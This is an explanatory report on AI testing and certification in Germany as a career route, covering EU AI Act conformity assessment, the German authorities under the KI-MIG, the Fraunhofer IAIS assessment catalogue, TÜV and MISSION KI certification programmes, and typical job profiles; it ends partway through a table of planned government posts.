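# AI testing and certification in Germany as a route into AI evaluation work

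## When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessment, and who does it in Germany

AI testing and certification means checking AI systems against stated requirements and recording the result in a form that buyers and authorities can use. In Germany, research institutes, inspection companies such as the TÜV groups and several public bodies do this work, partly because of the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many tools for hiring, face recognition and medical diagnosis. The provider of such a system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before sale or first use.

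A conformity assessment shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It overlaps with AI evaluation and AI audits. AI evaluation measures what an AI model or system does, using tests with a stated method and result. For example, an evaluator might run a face-matching system on thousands of image pairs and report how often it errs for different groups of people. An AI audit is a structured check of a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, using documents and interviews as well as tests. Some conformity assessments involve a good deal of evaluation, while others consist mostly of reviewing documents, which in many cases the provider does itself.

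### From legal requirement to CE mark

*Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), an overview by the German electrical engineering association VDE, lists the requirements in the Act that an assessment checks: risk management, the quality and representativeness of the data, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An assessment also covers the provider's quality management system, the written rules and responsibilities by which a company develops its product and monitors it after sale. These requirements are broad, and the Act sets no maximum error rate for a CV-screening tool, for example.

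Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. Where standards are missing, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead. The standards are late, and in February 2026 VDE still described prEN 18285 as forthcoming. That standard is to set out the phases, evidence and audit depth of an AI conformity assessment.

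Where the law calls for an outside assessor, only a notified body will do: an organisation that a member state has designated for the task and reported to the Commission. The usual way for a company to show that it is fit for this is accreditation, a national authority's confirmation that it is competent and impartial. In Germany that authority is DAkkS, the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle. It works with the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards. Four of its employees, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, name the ones that matter for AI:

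- EN ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies
- EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, for bodies that audit and certify management systems
- EN ISO/IEC 17025, for testing and calibration laboratories
- EN ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products, services and processes

The association of European accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own outside assessment procedure, set out in Annex VII. It reasons that Annex VII requires an assessment of the technical documentation as well as an audit of the management system, and that assessing the documentation belongs to product certification. The preference is not binding, but neither the EU nor the member states had set a standard of their own when Jacobs and colleagues wrote. The preference means that a notified body needs people who can judge a technical file as well as people who can audit a company.

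Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the provider's own statement, even when an outside body has assessed the product, and it does not protect the provider against product liability claims.

### Article 43, case by case

A system can be high-risk because of its area of use or because it falls under EU product law. Annex III of the Act lists the areas of use: biometrics in point 1, and critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and others in points 2 to 8. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. Under the product laws listed in Annex I, AI is high-risk if it is a covered product or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product.

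Article 43 prescribes the internal control procedure in Annex VI for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring and education. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation, and no notified body takes part.

A provider of a biometric system that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may use internal control or go to a notified body. If standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use the notified-body procedure in Annex VII. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, then monitors the quality management system and carries out further tests of the AI system. Special rules apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

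Section A of Annex I to the AI Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in these products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Most of these laws draw on a common EU set of eight modules, lettered A to H, which range from self-checks by the manufacturer to full quality assurance overseen by a notified body. Some let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. The AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Products under Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, stay almost wholly outside the Act until their own laws take up its requirements.

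A program that ranks job applications falls under Annex III, which covers employment, and the exemption for minor tasks is of little help because a ranking plainly influences who gets an interview. The provider sets up its quality management system, compiles the technical documentation, checks both against the Act's requirements, signs the declaration and affixes the CE mark. Nobody from outside has to assess the program before it goes on sale, though the provider can buy a voluntary certificate from an inspection company.

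A system that picks out banned fans from camera images at a stadium gate performs remote biometric identification. Its provider may do its own assessment, as the maker of the hiring program does, only if the set of standards is complete and the provider applies it fully. Otherwise, the provider needs a notified body. The legal demand for outside assessors is therefore greatest while the standards are missing, and it may shrink once they arrive.

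The third case is software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans. The EU's medical device law puts devices into classes from I to III by intended purpose and risk. If the software's class requires assessment by a notified body, the software is also high-risk under the AI Act, and one procedure covers both laws. If the class does not require this, the software is not high-risk by this route, and the AI Act adds no assessment. This could change, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising medical device law in a way that would also amend the list in Annex I.

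The "high-risk" category covers far more AI systems than those that need an outside assessment. Only one of the eight areas in Annex III can require assessment by a notified body, and only under a certain condition. For regulated products, the outside assessment is generally one that the product's law already required, which now also covers AI. The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to other Annex III areas by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but for someone planning a career this is only a possibility.

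### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed changes to the Act on 19 November 2025. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A law firm's summary, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, gives missing standards as the main reason for the Annex III delay, because companies would have had to prove conformity without them.

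Machinery also moved from Section A to Section B of the product list, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Older accounts of the AI Act often use machinery as the standard example of a product with a compulsory AI assessment, so they are out of date on this point.

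A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling that type without new certification, as long as the design does not change significantly. Until December 2027, then, assessors who work on the Act's high-risk rules are selling preparation and voluntary checks, and compulsory work will probably build up slowly after that.

### Who does what in Germany

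The KI-MIG, in force since 29 July 2026, is the German law that names the responsible authorities. It distinguishes between those that designate and monitor the assessors and those that monitor the market. The KI-MIG is the first article of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette.

| Task | AI in regulated products (Annex I, Section A) | Biometric systems | Hiring, education and other Annex III areas |
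|---|---|---|---|
| Designating notified bodies | The authority that already does this under the product's law | BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, for now | No notified body in the procedure |
| Assessing and monitoring those bodies | The organisation that already does this under the product's law | DAkkS | No notified body in the procedure |
| Market surveillance | The product's existing authority | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur, or the financial regulator BaFin for regulated finance |

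The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates energy and telecoms networks, has the widest remit. It is also the national contact point and the central office for complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It coordinates the other authorities and is setting up a regulatory sandbox, where companies, especially smaller ones, can develop and test AI systems under supervision. For AI in policing, border control and the courts, the law creates an independent chamber within the agency, made up of its president and two vice-presidents. The federal states supervise the AI that their own public bodies use. None of these authorities certifies products. They step in once a system is on the market or in use, and they can demand documents and access.

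DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, has a limited role. EU law lets a member state give its accreditation body the job of assessing and monitoring assessors, according to the explanatory memorandum to the government's bill in the Bundestag. Germany has expressly done this for biometrics. For products, it has kept the existing arrangement under each product law.

DAkkS assesses companies that want to become notified bodies for biometric systems. If the BSI is satisfied that a company meets the Act's conditions, it authorises the company and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects. In its application, the company must also list the codes for the systems it can assess. The codes cover types of biometric system, product laws and technologies, with separate codes for image and video data, text, generative AI, and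 newer techniques including AI agents. A company that wants the generative AI code will need staff who understand generative models.

The KI-MIG appoints authorities but leaves it to companies to apply to become notified bodies, so its entry into force did not by itself create any German notified bodies for the AI Act. NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, lists which ones hold a designation and for what. A notified body under one of the Section A laws may assess the AI in those products under its existing designation, provided that the earlier designation procedure examined certain points of independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

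### Criticism of the system

Jacobs and colleagues, who write in their own name and not for DAkkS, object to how the Act borrows its risk classes from product law. Those laws sort products by hazards such as injury or toxicity, and most of their drafters never considered that a product might contain AI. If the product law doesn't require a third-party assessment, the AI inside is not high-risk, even if it performs a safety function and makes the product more dangerous. Their best example is the custom-made medical device. Most such devices need no outside assessment, even in classes where a mass-produced equivalent would, so the high-risk rules don't apply to AI in them.

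Tying the AI Act to existing procedures spares manufacturers two parallel assessments of one product, which the Commission wanted from the start. But avoiding a duplicate assessment does not justify having none, as happens with the custom-made device. The Omnibus has not closed this gap. If anything, it has narrowed the high-risk class, because AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

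The four also objected that several of the modules in product law examine the product but never audit the quality management of the organisation that makes it. They argue that this is not enough for AI, because a system may keep learning after sale or be too opaque to predict, so a single inspection shows little and much depends on how the company handles changes and unexpected behaviour. They noted that the Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added the missing audit but removed the technical checks of the AI system.

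The law has since changed on this point. The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it ten days before the Omnibus took effect. In the final text, the European Union added the audit and surveillance of quality management for AI in Section A products and kept the technical checks. The complaint still holds for internal control, where the provider checks its own quality management once and no outsider later checks whether it works.

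Legal scholars had earlier criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The Omnibus keeps this arrangement even where the EU's AI Office is responsible for the assessment, chiefly for certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. In those cases, the Commission engages a notified body, and the provider pays it directly.

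The reply is that notified bodies are supervised. They must be independent and impartial, and DAkkS, the accreditation body that checks and monitors them, is a non-profit public authority with no competitors in Germany. Under the KI-MIG, the authority that designates a notified body can attach conditions to the designation, limit its duration and reserve the right to revoke it. These constraints put a careless certifier's business at risk, but the companies being assessed still pay the fees. Much therefore depends on how closely DAkkS and the designating authorities examine individual assessments, and they have had little occasion to do so under the AI Act.

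## How the Fraunhofer assessment catalogue turns principles into tests

The AI Act's requirements don't include figures, and the standards that should supply them are late. German researchers took up this problem before the Act existed. Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (May 2019) announced a catalogue for certifying AI, developed with the participation of the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office. Fraunhofer IAIS is an applied research institute near Bonn, and KI.NRW is the AI platform of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which paid for the work.

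Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues published the catalogue in German as *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* in July 2021 and in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* in January 2023. Expert groups had already written many guidelines for trustworthy AI, but these were too abstract for anyone who had to check a particular program. The catalogue is a free guide of about 160 pages for developers who want to build AI programs well and assessors who want to examine them.

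The catalogue also became a basis for ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), a flagship project of KI.NRW. There, the Fraunhofer institute works with the BSI, the German standards body DIN and other research partners on criteria, methods and tools for third-party assessments.

### The procedure, step by step

An assessment examines an "AI application", meaning a machine-learning model and the software around it, doing a particular job in a particular setting. It starts with an AI profile, which briefly describes the application's task, its inputs and outputs, and the type of model. The profile also covers how much people supervise the application, whether it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used.

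The next step is to rate the need for protection in each of six dimensions as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. A dimension rated low needs no further assessment. For example, software that predicts machine failures has a low need for protection in the fairness dimension. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did no harm, a program producing random outputs would be good enough.

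| Dimension | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between humans and the AI application; information and empowerment of users and affected people |
| Transparency | Transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
| Reliability | Reliability in standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics |
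| Safety and security | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
| Data protection | Personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics |

"Control of dynamics" covers changes after the assessment. The inputs may drift from the training data, the law may change, or the model may keep learning and get worse.

In every dimension rated medium or high, the assessor goes through the risk areas one at a time. A risk analysis identifies what could go wrong in the application and leads to an objective, which defines when the remaining risk would be acceptable. The objective needs criteria, including where possible a metric with a target interval. For machine translation, one such metric is the BLEU score, which compares the output with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends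 a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

The developer then documents measures against the risks in four areas: the data, the AI component (the model with its pre- and post-processing), the software in which it is embedded, and operation. For fairness, a developer might rebalance the training data, adjust the training objective, correct the outputs and monitor them in use. Some measures need only a document, while others need a test report or a process description. The developer does not have to take every listed measure, but the chosen ones must together reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

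From there, the assessor works back up, first recording in an overall assessment of each risk area which criteria the application missed. Missing a criterion does not automatically mean the application fails. For each dimension, the assessor then judges whether the remaining risks are negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

The last step weighs conflicts between dimensions. A bank's credit-scoring program, for example, usually becomes more accurate with more data about each customer, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less. An application counts as trustworthy if all remaining risks are negligible. It cannot count as trustworthy if it has an unacceptable risk in any dimension that rated medium or high. For risks in between, it can pass only if the assessor can justify the priority chosen and plausibly show that the risks are hard to avoid because reducing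 them would make something else worse, not merely because the developer ran out of time or money.

### A constructed example: screening job applications

In a hypothetical example, a company has a tool that reads job applications and selects people for interview. In a test, it selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women.

| Step | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| AI profile | Reads applications and selects people for interview; recruiters see only those selected |
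| Need for protection (fairness) | High, because the output decides who gets a chance at a job |
| Group at risk | Women, compared with men |
| Meaning of fairness | Statistical parity: similar selection rates for both groups |
| Metric and target | Lower selection rate divided by the higher one; at least 0.80 |
| Test result | 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Overall assessment | Target missed, deviation documented |

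How much the result means depends on the sample size. With *n* people in each group, the gap of 9 percentage points has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/*n* + 0.21 × 0.79/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from about −3 to +21 points, so the tool might not favour men at all. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about +5 to +13, and chance is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

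Even then, the tool may still meet the target of 0.80, because with 1,000 people per group the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.82. The assessor has to describe the test data and justify their selection, but the catalogue sets no minimum sample size for its fairness tests.

The 0.70 figure also doesn't determine which definition of fairness to use. The catalogue lists 19, and some conflict. Suppose that 30% of the men and 21% of the women were suited to the job, and the tool picked exactly those people. It would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy a definition based on equal error rates but miss the parity target. If the label "suited" came from the past decisions of biased managers, though, the tool's perfect score would only show that it had learned their bias.

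The catalogue does not prescribe 0.80 either. Whoever sets the target has to justify it for this use and explain which differences in treatment are acceptable and why they are compatible with equal-treatment law. After the test, somebody must decide whether to repair the tool, restrict its use or accept the remaining risk. Poretschkin and colleagues want a designated authority inside the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for that risk.

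### Testing a product and auditing a process

Comparing selection rates is a product test because it examines what the tool does. A process auditor would ask who at the company checks for bias, how often, and what happens when a check fails. Poretschkin notes in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that process audits assume that good processes lead to good applications. The assumption is often reasonable, but a company could hold every review on schedule and still sell a tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. Product tests have a different weakness because their results can become invalid once the model learns something new or different people start to apply.

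The catalogue is mainly a guide to product assessment, with some process requirements for after launch. Before launch, the assessor judges only whether the planned processes would be good enough, but once the system is in operation, the assessor should also check that those processes exist and work.

AI products are harder to test than ordinary software. Testers can usually split a conventional program into small units, test each one and combine the results. They can rarely split a neural network this way, so they have to test it as a whole, and the range of possible inputs is often almost unlimited.

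### What the institute's test tools automate

The institute has built software for this work and described it in a May 2023 white paper, *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*. The paper distinguishes three depths of assessment. At level 1, the assessor reviews documents, for instance with the help of the catalogue. At level 2, qualified assessors also run technical tests, for which they can use the institute's software. Level 3 adds a formal argument that the developer has dealt with all AI risks. In 2023, such arguments were still a research topic for many kinds of model.

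Each tool takes over a different part of the search for errors:

- **AIBench** puts several models through the same tests, repeats the runs and checks whether the differences are statistically sound.
- **Semantic testing** measures performance separately for features that people understand, such as the colour of a car. A good average can hide the fact that a model often overlooks cars of one colour.
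- **Fuzzy testing** makes random changes to test inputs. It keeps those that cause errors or activate parts of the network that earlier tests hardly reached.
- **RuleCreator** looks for conditions under which failures cluster. The white paper's example is a speech system that fails for men with a Frisian accent.
- **ScrutinAI** displays data and errors so that an expert can look for patterns.
- **Uncertainty estimation** attaches a degree of confidence to each output, so that people can catch the doubtful ones.

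In the screening example, RuleCreator might reveal that the tool mostly rejects women with a career break, so the developer would know where to look. It could not determine whether a career break is a fair reason for rejection. The white paper recommends that assessment specialists work closely with people who know the field where the AI will be used.

### Pilot assessments

Fraunhofer reports in *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* that many pilot projects have tested the catalogue successfully. Fraunhofer is describing its own product and gives no results for individual systems.

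A trial from Austria is more informative. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger (2025) applied two of the six dimensions to EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. EmoPy is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film's plot changes with the viewer's emotions. They judged that the system could be certified for reliability once its documentation and robustness testing improved, but not for fairness without significant further work.

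The system failed on fairness for lack of evidence, not because anyone had measured a disadvantage for a particular group. Nobody had defined the groups at risk or chosen a fairness metric, and the analysis of possible bias was too limited. Failing a system on these grounds is sensible when the burden of proof lies with the developer.

Autischer and colleagues found the step-by-step structure generally effective, but the process took a lot of time and some questions were nearly redundant. They also could not fill the gaps in the documentation because development of the system had ended. This was one trial of one system, but it suggests that an outsider will struggle to complete an assessment without a developer available to answer questions.

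### Limits of the method

The catalogue deliberately sets no fixed thresholds, because a minimum that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another, as the two BLEU scores show. As a result, two competent assessors can choose different metrics or targets and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Both would have to give their reasons, so a third person could at least see where they disagreed. But a buyer who sees only the word "trustworthy" learns little about how demanding the targets were.

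The method also relies heavily on the developer's documentation. Of the eight measures in the main fairness risk area, three call for tests and the other five call only for documents. An assessor may run independent tests instead of accepting the developer's results, and Poretschkin and colleagues say this gives more assurance. Independent testing also takes more time and requires access to a working system.

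The method needs an application with a defined purpose. Without one, the assessor cannot say what damage a failure would do, and so cannot rate the need for protection. The catalogue also generally assumes a single AI component. An assessor can examine several models one by one, but the catalogue gives no guidance on how they interact.

### The reply for foundation models

Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are harder to assess this way because people can use them for almost anything. The institute responded with a white paper, published in German in January 2024 and in English that April. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) keeps the risk-based method and applies it to the application built on the model.

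The argument for testing the finished application draws on an analogy with programming. A team that lets a model write part of its code should still test the finished program against its specification. In the same way, a lender that builds a credit-scoring service on a language model still has to show that the service is fair and reliable. The developer defines the task and the area of use, analyses the risks, and sets metrics before selecting a suitable foundation model. The next steps are choosing data for development and testing, running the tests, and monitoring the service in operation.

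This works well for a narrow service such as sorting invoices. It is less convincing for a customer chatbot that accepts any text, because the chatbot's range of possible inputs is almost as wide as the underlying model's.

Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to systematically describe the possible inputs to a general-purpose model itself, so developers compare models on benchmarks instead of running targeted tests. The model's context of use is also hard to define, which leaves a risk analysis without a firm basis. Because the providers have so much market power, an outside assessment of the model's trustworthiness depends on pressure from regulators or customers. The white paper therefore extends the catalogue to many more products, but it offers no method for identifying a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities.

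### Use today and the European standards

In February 2025 the institute opened a department for AI assurance and assessments, headed by Poretschkin. Its announcement, *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025), calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany and says that numerous companies already use it. The institute is praising its own catalogue, but other organisations have taken up the approach. MISSION KI, a federally funded initiative in which the institute takes part, builds on the catalogue. VDE sells assessments under the MISSION KI quality standard, and these also begin with an analysis of the need for protection.

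Fraunhofer IAIS says the catalogue has also contributed to international standardisation, but does not name a standard in its announcement. Poretschkin has headed the working group on testing and certification for the German AI standardisation roadmap. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so a provider who follows it is not legally presumed to meet the AI Act.

The catalogue's practical use under the Act is in preparing the technical file. Poretschkin and colleagues compared their documentation steps with the Commission's 2021 draft and found that the steps covered four points of its list of required documents and part of a fifth. Lawmakers later changed the Act, so a provider has to check the file against the final text. Once prEN 18285 and the other European standards are published, assessors will probably follow them for the order of work and the required evidence, and use the catalogue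 to help choose metrics and measures.

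## The TÜV AI.Lab, the Hessian testing hub and the jobs in AI testing

The TÜV companies are the best-known assessors in Germany. TÜV stands for Technischer Überwachungsverein, or technical inspection association, and most Germans know the name from the regular roadworthiness test for cars. TÜV SÜD, one of the largest, began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and now has more than 26,000 employees in about 50 countries. The TÜV companies compete with one another and with other inspection groups such as DEKRA.

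Five TÜV companies (TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen) founded the TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in October 2023. The lab develops measurable criteria and test methods for AI and helps to write standards, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a profile published by EUSAiR, an EU project in which the lab takes part. With TÜV SÜD, it also offers the AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool that gives companies a first idea of which risk class their system falls into.

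### The joint certification programme

The TÜV companies will offer their first joint AI certificates from 2027, their trade association, TÜV-Verband, announced on 26 November 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. In September it had still expected them to start at the end of 2026, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*.

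The AI.Lab developed three certificates, which customers can choose separately. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, by the technology journalist René Hesse (2026), describes what the assessor does for each. The last two columns of the table add the implications for a buyer.

| Certificate | What the assessor does | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
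| AI Core Check | Checks basic quality and safety requirements for a system outside the high-risk area | The system met a basic set of requirements | Whether it is good enough for a riskier use |
| AI Risk Coverage | Assesses the risks of a specific use, then checks documents and visits the site to see how the provider limits them | The provider knows the main risks and has controls for them | How the system behaves in an independent test |
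| AI Assurance | Additionally tests selected properties, such as robustness to unexpected inputs | The tested version met the requirements for those properties | All other properties, and later versions |

All three certificates are voluntary, and none replaces the conformity assessment under the AI Act. If the provider of a hiring tool bought AI Risk Coverage, it would still have to complete internal control before selling the tool.

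The hiring tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70 might pass AI Risk Coverage based on its provider's written procedures. An AI Assurance assessor would measure the ratio, but only if fairness is among the selected properties. A buyer therefore has to find out which certificate a product has and, for AI Assurance, which properties the assessor tested.

Three organisations took part in the pilot phase: the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, which works in nursing care. The TÜV-Verband says the phase is complete, but the lessons have yet to go into the final criteria. No results appear to have been published, so outsiders can't tell which certificates the three applied for, whether they passed or what the assessors found.

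Demand is also uncertain. In a survey of 1,009 people by the polling firm forsa, 73% called voluntary certificates and quality marks from independent bodies important. For safety checks, 55% trusted independent testing organisations most, and 6% trusted manufacturers most. These figures come from a study by the TÜV-Verband, whose members sell the certificates. The respondents were members of the public, so the survey doesn't show whether companies will pay for certification, which the number of jobs depends on.

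TÜV SÜD, part of the same group, also has its own voluntary mark for low-risk AI, as Valve World Expo reports in *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. The mark competes with the joint programme, and its first uses include software that controls automatic sliding doors to save energy.

### MISSION KI and the Hessian hub

Companies with AI systems below the high-risk threshold have a cheaper option. In November 2023, MISSION KI appointed six organisations to develop a voluntary quality label: VDE, Fraunhofer IAIS, the TÜV AI.Lab, PwC Germany, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub in Hesse. Two years later the partners presented an online testing portal and a quality standard for these systems, with criteria for each of six quality dimensions. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes both.

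A company can go through the whole procedure on its own and then receives a report on how far the system meets the criteria and where it could improve. The report is useful to a start-up answering a customer's questions, but without an outside assessor it is only as reliable as the company's own answers.

MISSION KI also set up two AI centres, according to acatech's *MISSION KI*. The one in Kaiserslautern belongs to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It advises founders and smaller companies on open-source testing tools, quality checks during development and the AI Act's risk classes. DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern* lists medical AI as the centre's particular focus.

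The State of Hesse and VDE founded the AI Quality & Testing Hub in December 2022 as a limited company. Its mission, according to VDE's *Focus on the quality of artificial intelligence* (2023), is to promote the quality of AI systems and make that quality verifiable. It was to do this through training, consulting and developing test tools. In an article on VDE's website about the opening, Sebastian Hallensleben, then VDE's head of AI, said the hub was needed because testers did not yet have agreed ways of judging AI, suitable tools or a certification standard.

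The hub now sells the AI Quality Testing Framework, which is supposed to test AI models of all kinds, in any industry, for trustworthiness and security. VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026) gives no metrics, thresholds or example results to support this claim. Bürkle, a computer scientist who had spent twelve years at Deutsche Bahn's IT subsidiary, became managing director on 1 July 2026, and the chair of the supervisory board wants him to establish the framework on the market. He succeeded Cord Schlötelburg. Michael Rammensee held the post in December 2023, so the hub has had at least three managing directors in under four years.

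VDE mentions projects with various partners but gives no number of employees, clients or completed tests, so readers cannot judge the hub's size or record from VDE's public statements. Applicants could ask how many systems the staff have tested and how much of the work is consulting.

### Research engineer at Fraunhofer or DFKI

No official statistics on vacancies in German AI testing seem to exist, and few adverts state a salary. Individual adverts from 2025 and 2026 are the best evidence of what employers want, although some of the posts are no longer available.

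The most detailed job advert comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, which was recruiting in spring 2025 for its new department for AI assurance and assessments. The researcher translates legal rules into technical requirements, develops test criteria, builds test tools and assesses real systems for clients. The work also includes advising clients, winning new projects and bringing research results into standards. One question in the advert is how to judge whether a credit-scoring system discriminates unfairly against applicants.

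Applicants need an excellent master's degree in computer science, physics or mathematics, and a doctorate is welcome. People from related fields such as legal informatics can apply if they have the technical background. The institute expects knowledge of machine learning, while experience with the AI Act, AI standards or security testing is a bonus. It requires advanced German (level C1) because staff have to explain technical matters to authorities and companies.

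The contract initially runs for two years and can be extended. Pay follows the TVöD, the collective agreement for the public sector, and the institute can add bonuses. The advert does not name a pay group, but jobs that require a master's degree are usually in group 13, which starts at about €4,900 a month before tax in the federal table that took effect in May 2026.

Students can start earlier, since researchers in the department may supervise them. The services of DFKI's Kaiserslautern centre suggest that a job there involves more time on advice and workshops and less on formal assessment, but its page lists no entry requirements or pay.

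### Method developer at the TÜV AI.Lab

The AI.Lab's specialists develop test scenarios and methods, work on standards and study uses of AI in sectors such as vehicles, medicine and robotics. Its staff's job titles include AI solution architect and AI certification manager. As part of this work, its chief executive and its certification manager gave a talk for smaller companies, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), which went from the AI Act's risk classes to technical tests of fairness.

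The lab is small. Remote Rocketship's *Remote Jobs at TÜV AI.Lab* lists 2 to 10 employees, while the company directory Populer lists 11 to 50. Neither is a reliable source for staff numbers, but both figures suggest few openings.

The adverts are also less about evaluation than the lab's purpose suggests. Remote Rocketship lists a job for a senior software engineer to build web applications, with German required. In *Studentischer Mitarbeiter (m/w/d) Grafik & Design*, TÜV AI.Lab sought a student to do graphics and design work for at least ten hours a week, with German and English at C1. The advert offers "competitive compensation" but gives no figure. There is no public evidence of what degree a method developer needs or what the job pays. A background like the one Fraunhofer IAIS asks for would be reasonable preparation.

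### Auditor or tester at a TÜV company

Auditors visit companies, interview staff and read records to decide whether a management system meets a standard. TÜV companies have long done these audits for quality and information security, and their job adverts for information-security auditors show how people enter the profession.

A TÜV Rheinland advert for auditors of ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, offers newcomers on-the-job training at a full-time salary. Applicants must have a degree in IT or engineering or a vocational qualification as a technician or master craftsman, along with several years of practical IT work and fluent German. Auditors plan and lead audits, support the sales team and spend 60 to 70% of their time travelling. The contract is permanent and includes a share of profits, but the advert does not state the salary.

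TÜV SÜD has also advertised for people who want to qualify as lead auditors in information security. An advert for a fully qualified lead auditor on the job board Jobijoba requires at least four years in IT, two of them in information security.

The counterpart for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification is voluntary, and TÜV NORD tells its customers that it does not automatically meet all legal requirements. A company can integrate this system with its other management systems, so an information-security auditor could probably move into AI by learning the extra subject matter. Like other management-system audits, these audits involve little or no testing of models.

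ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An audit team must collectively understand AI technology, its risks and the management system being audited. The certification body must define the necessary competence and check that its auditors have it. A newcomer therefore qualifies through an employer, by training and supervised audits, rather than just by sitting an ISO/IEC 42006 exam.

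Technical testers do different work, and their job titles vary. DEKRA has advertised for a "trustworthy AI engineer" with at least three years' experience in AI and IT consulting. IABG's *(Senior) AI Assurance Consultant (m/f/d)* (2026) advertised for a consultant on the safety, robustness and governance of AI in safety-critical settings at the engineering company, which is near Munich. Titles can also mislead. TÜV SÜD's *Senior Quality Engineer* has "Data Analytics & AI" in its full title, but the person would test new features of the company's software, not assess clients' AI.

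### Accreditation or market-surveillance official

Public authorities are the only employers that have published a plan for new posts. The federal government listed these posts in March 2026 in its bill for the KI-MIG, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

| Authority | Planned posts | Of these, in the higher service |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur, specialist work | 33.2 | 23 |
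| Bundesnetzagentur, support functions | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| BSI, the cybersecurity office | 13 | 11 |
| ZITiS, which develops IT for the security authorities | 8 | 5 |
| BAuA, the occupational safety institute | 5 | 1 |

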